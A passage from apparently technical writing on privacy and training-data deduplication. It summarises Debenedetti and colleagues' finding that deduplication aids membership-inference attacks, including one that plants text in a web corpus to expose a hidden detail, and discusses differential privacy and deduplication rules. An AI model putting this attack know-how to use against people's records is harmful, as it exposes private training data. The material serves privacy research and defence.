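Debenedetti and colleagues found that deduplication can make it easier to identify which images a small image classifier was trained on. When the pipeline deleted every copy of a duplicated image, their test identified 98% of the targeted training images while wrongly flagging only 0.01% of the others. Without deduplication, the best earlier test identified 6.3% at the same error rate. When the pipeline kept one copy, as most text pipelines do, their test's success rate fell to 41% for exact duplicates but only to 90% for near-duplicates. They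 also describe a version for text that could reveal one unknown detail in an otherwise known form, but give no measurements for it.

The attacker needs to know roughly what the record contains and must get text into the corpus before training. This is possible for web data, which anyone can add to, but much harder for a hospital's own notes. Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend deduplication because they consider leaving duplicates in the data far riskier. They also found that filters to stop a model from outputting training text can reveal what the training data contain, so output filtering is not a safe substitute.

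The usual differential privacy calculation no longer holds after deduplication, because it assumes that adding a record changes only one example, and now it may change several. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024) partly address this in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, where they derive a corrected guarantee that depends on how much one record can alter the treatment of the rest. If a record can affect only a few others, the guarantee weakens slightly. Otherwise the developer needs to add more noise or remove duplicates in a different way.

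The deduplication rule determines how large this effect can be. Yang and colleagues keep the lowest-numbered document in each bucket, so adding one document to a batch can remove at most one other document from that batch per band, or 16 with 16 bands. Clustering has no fixed limit, because a single new document can link many separate groups into one, and the pipeline then keeps only one document from the merged group.
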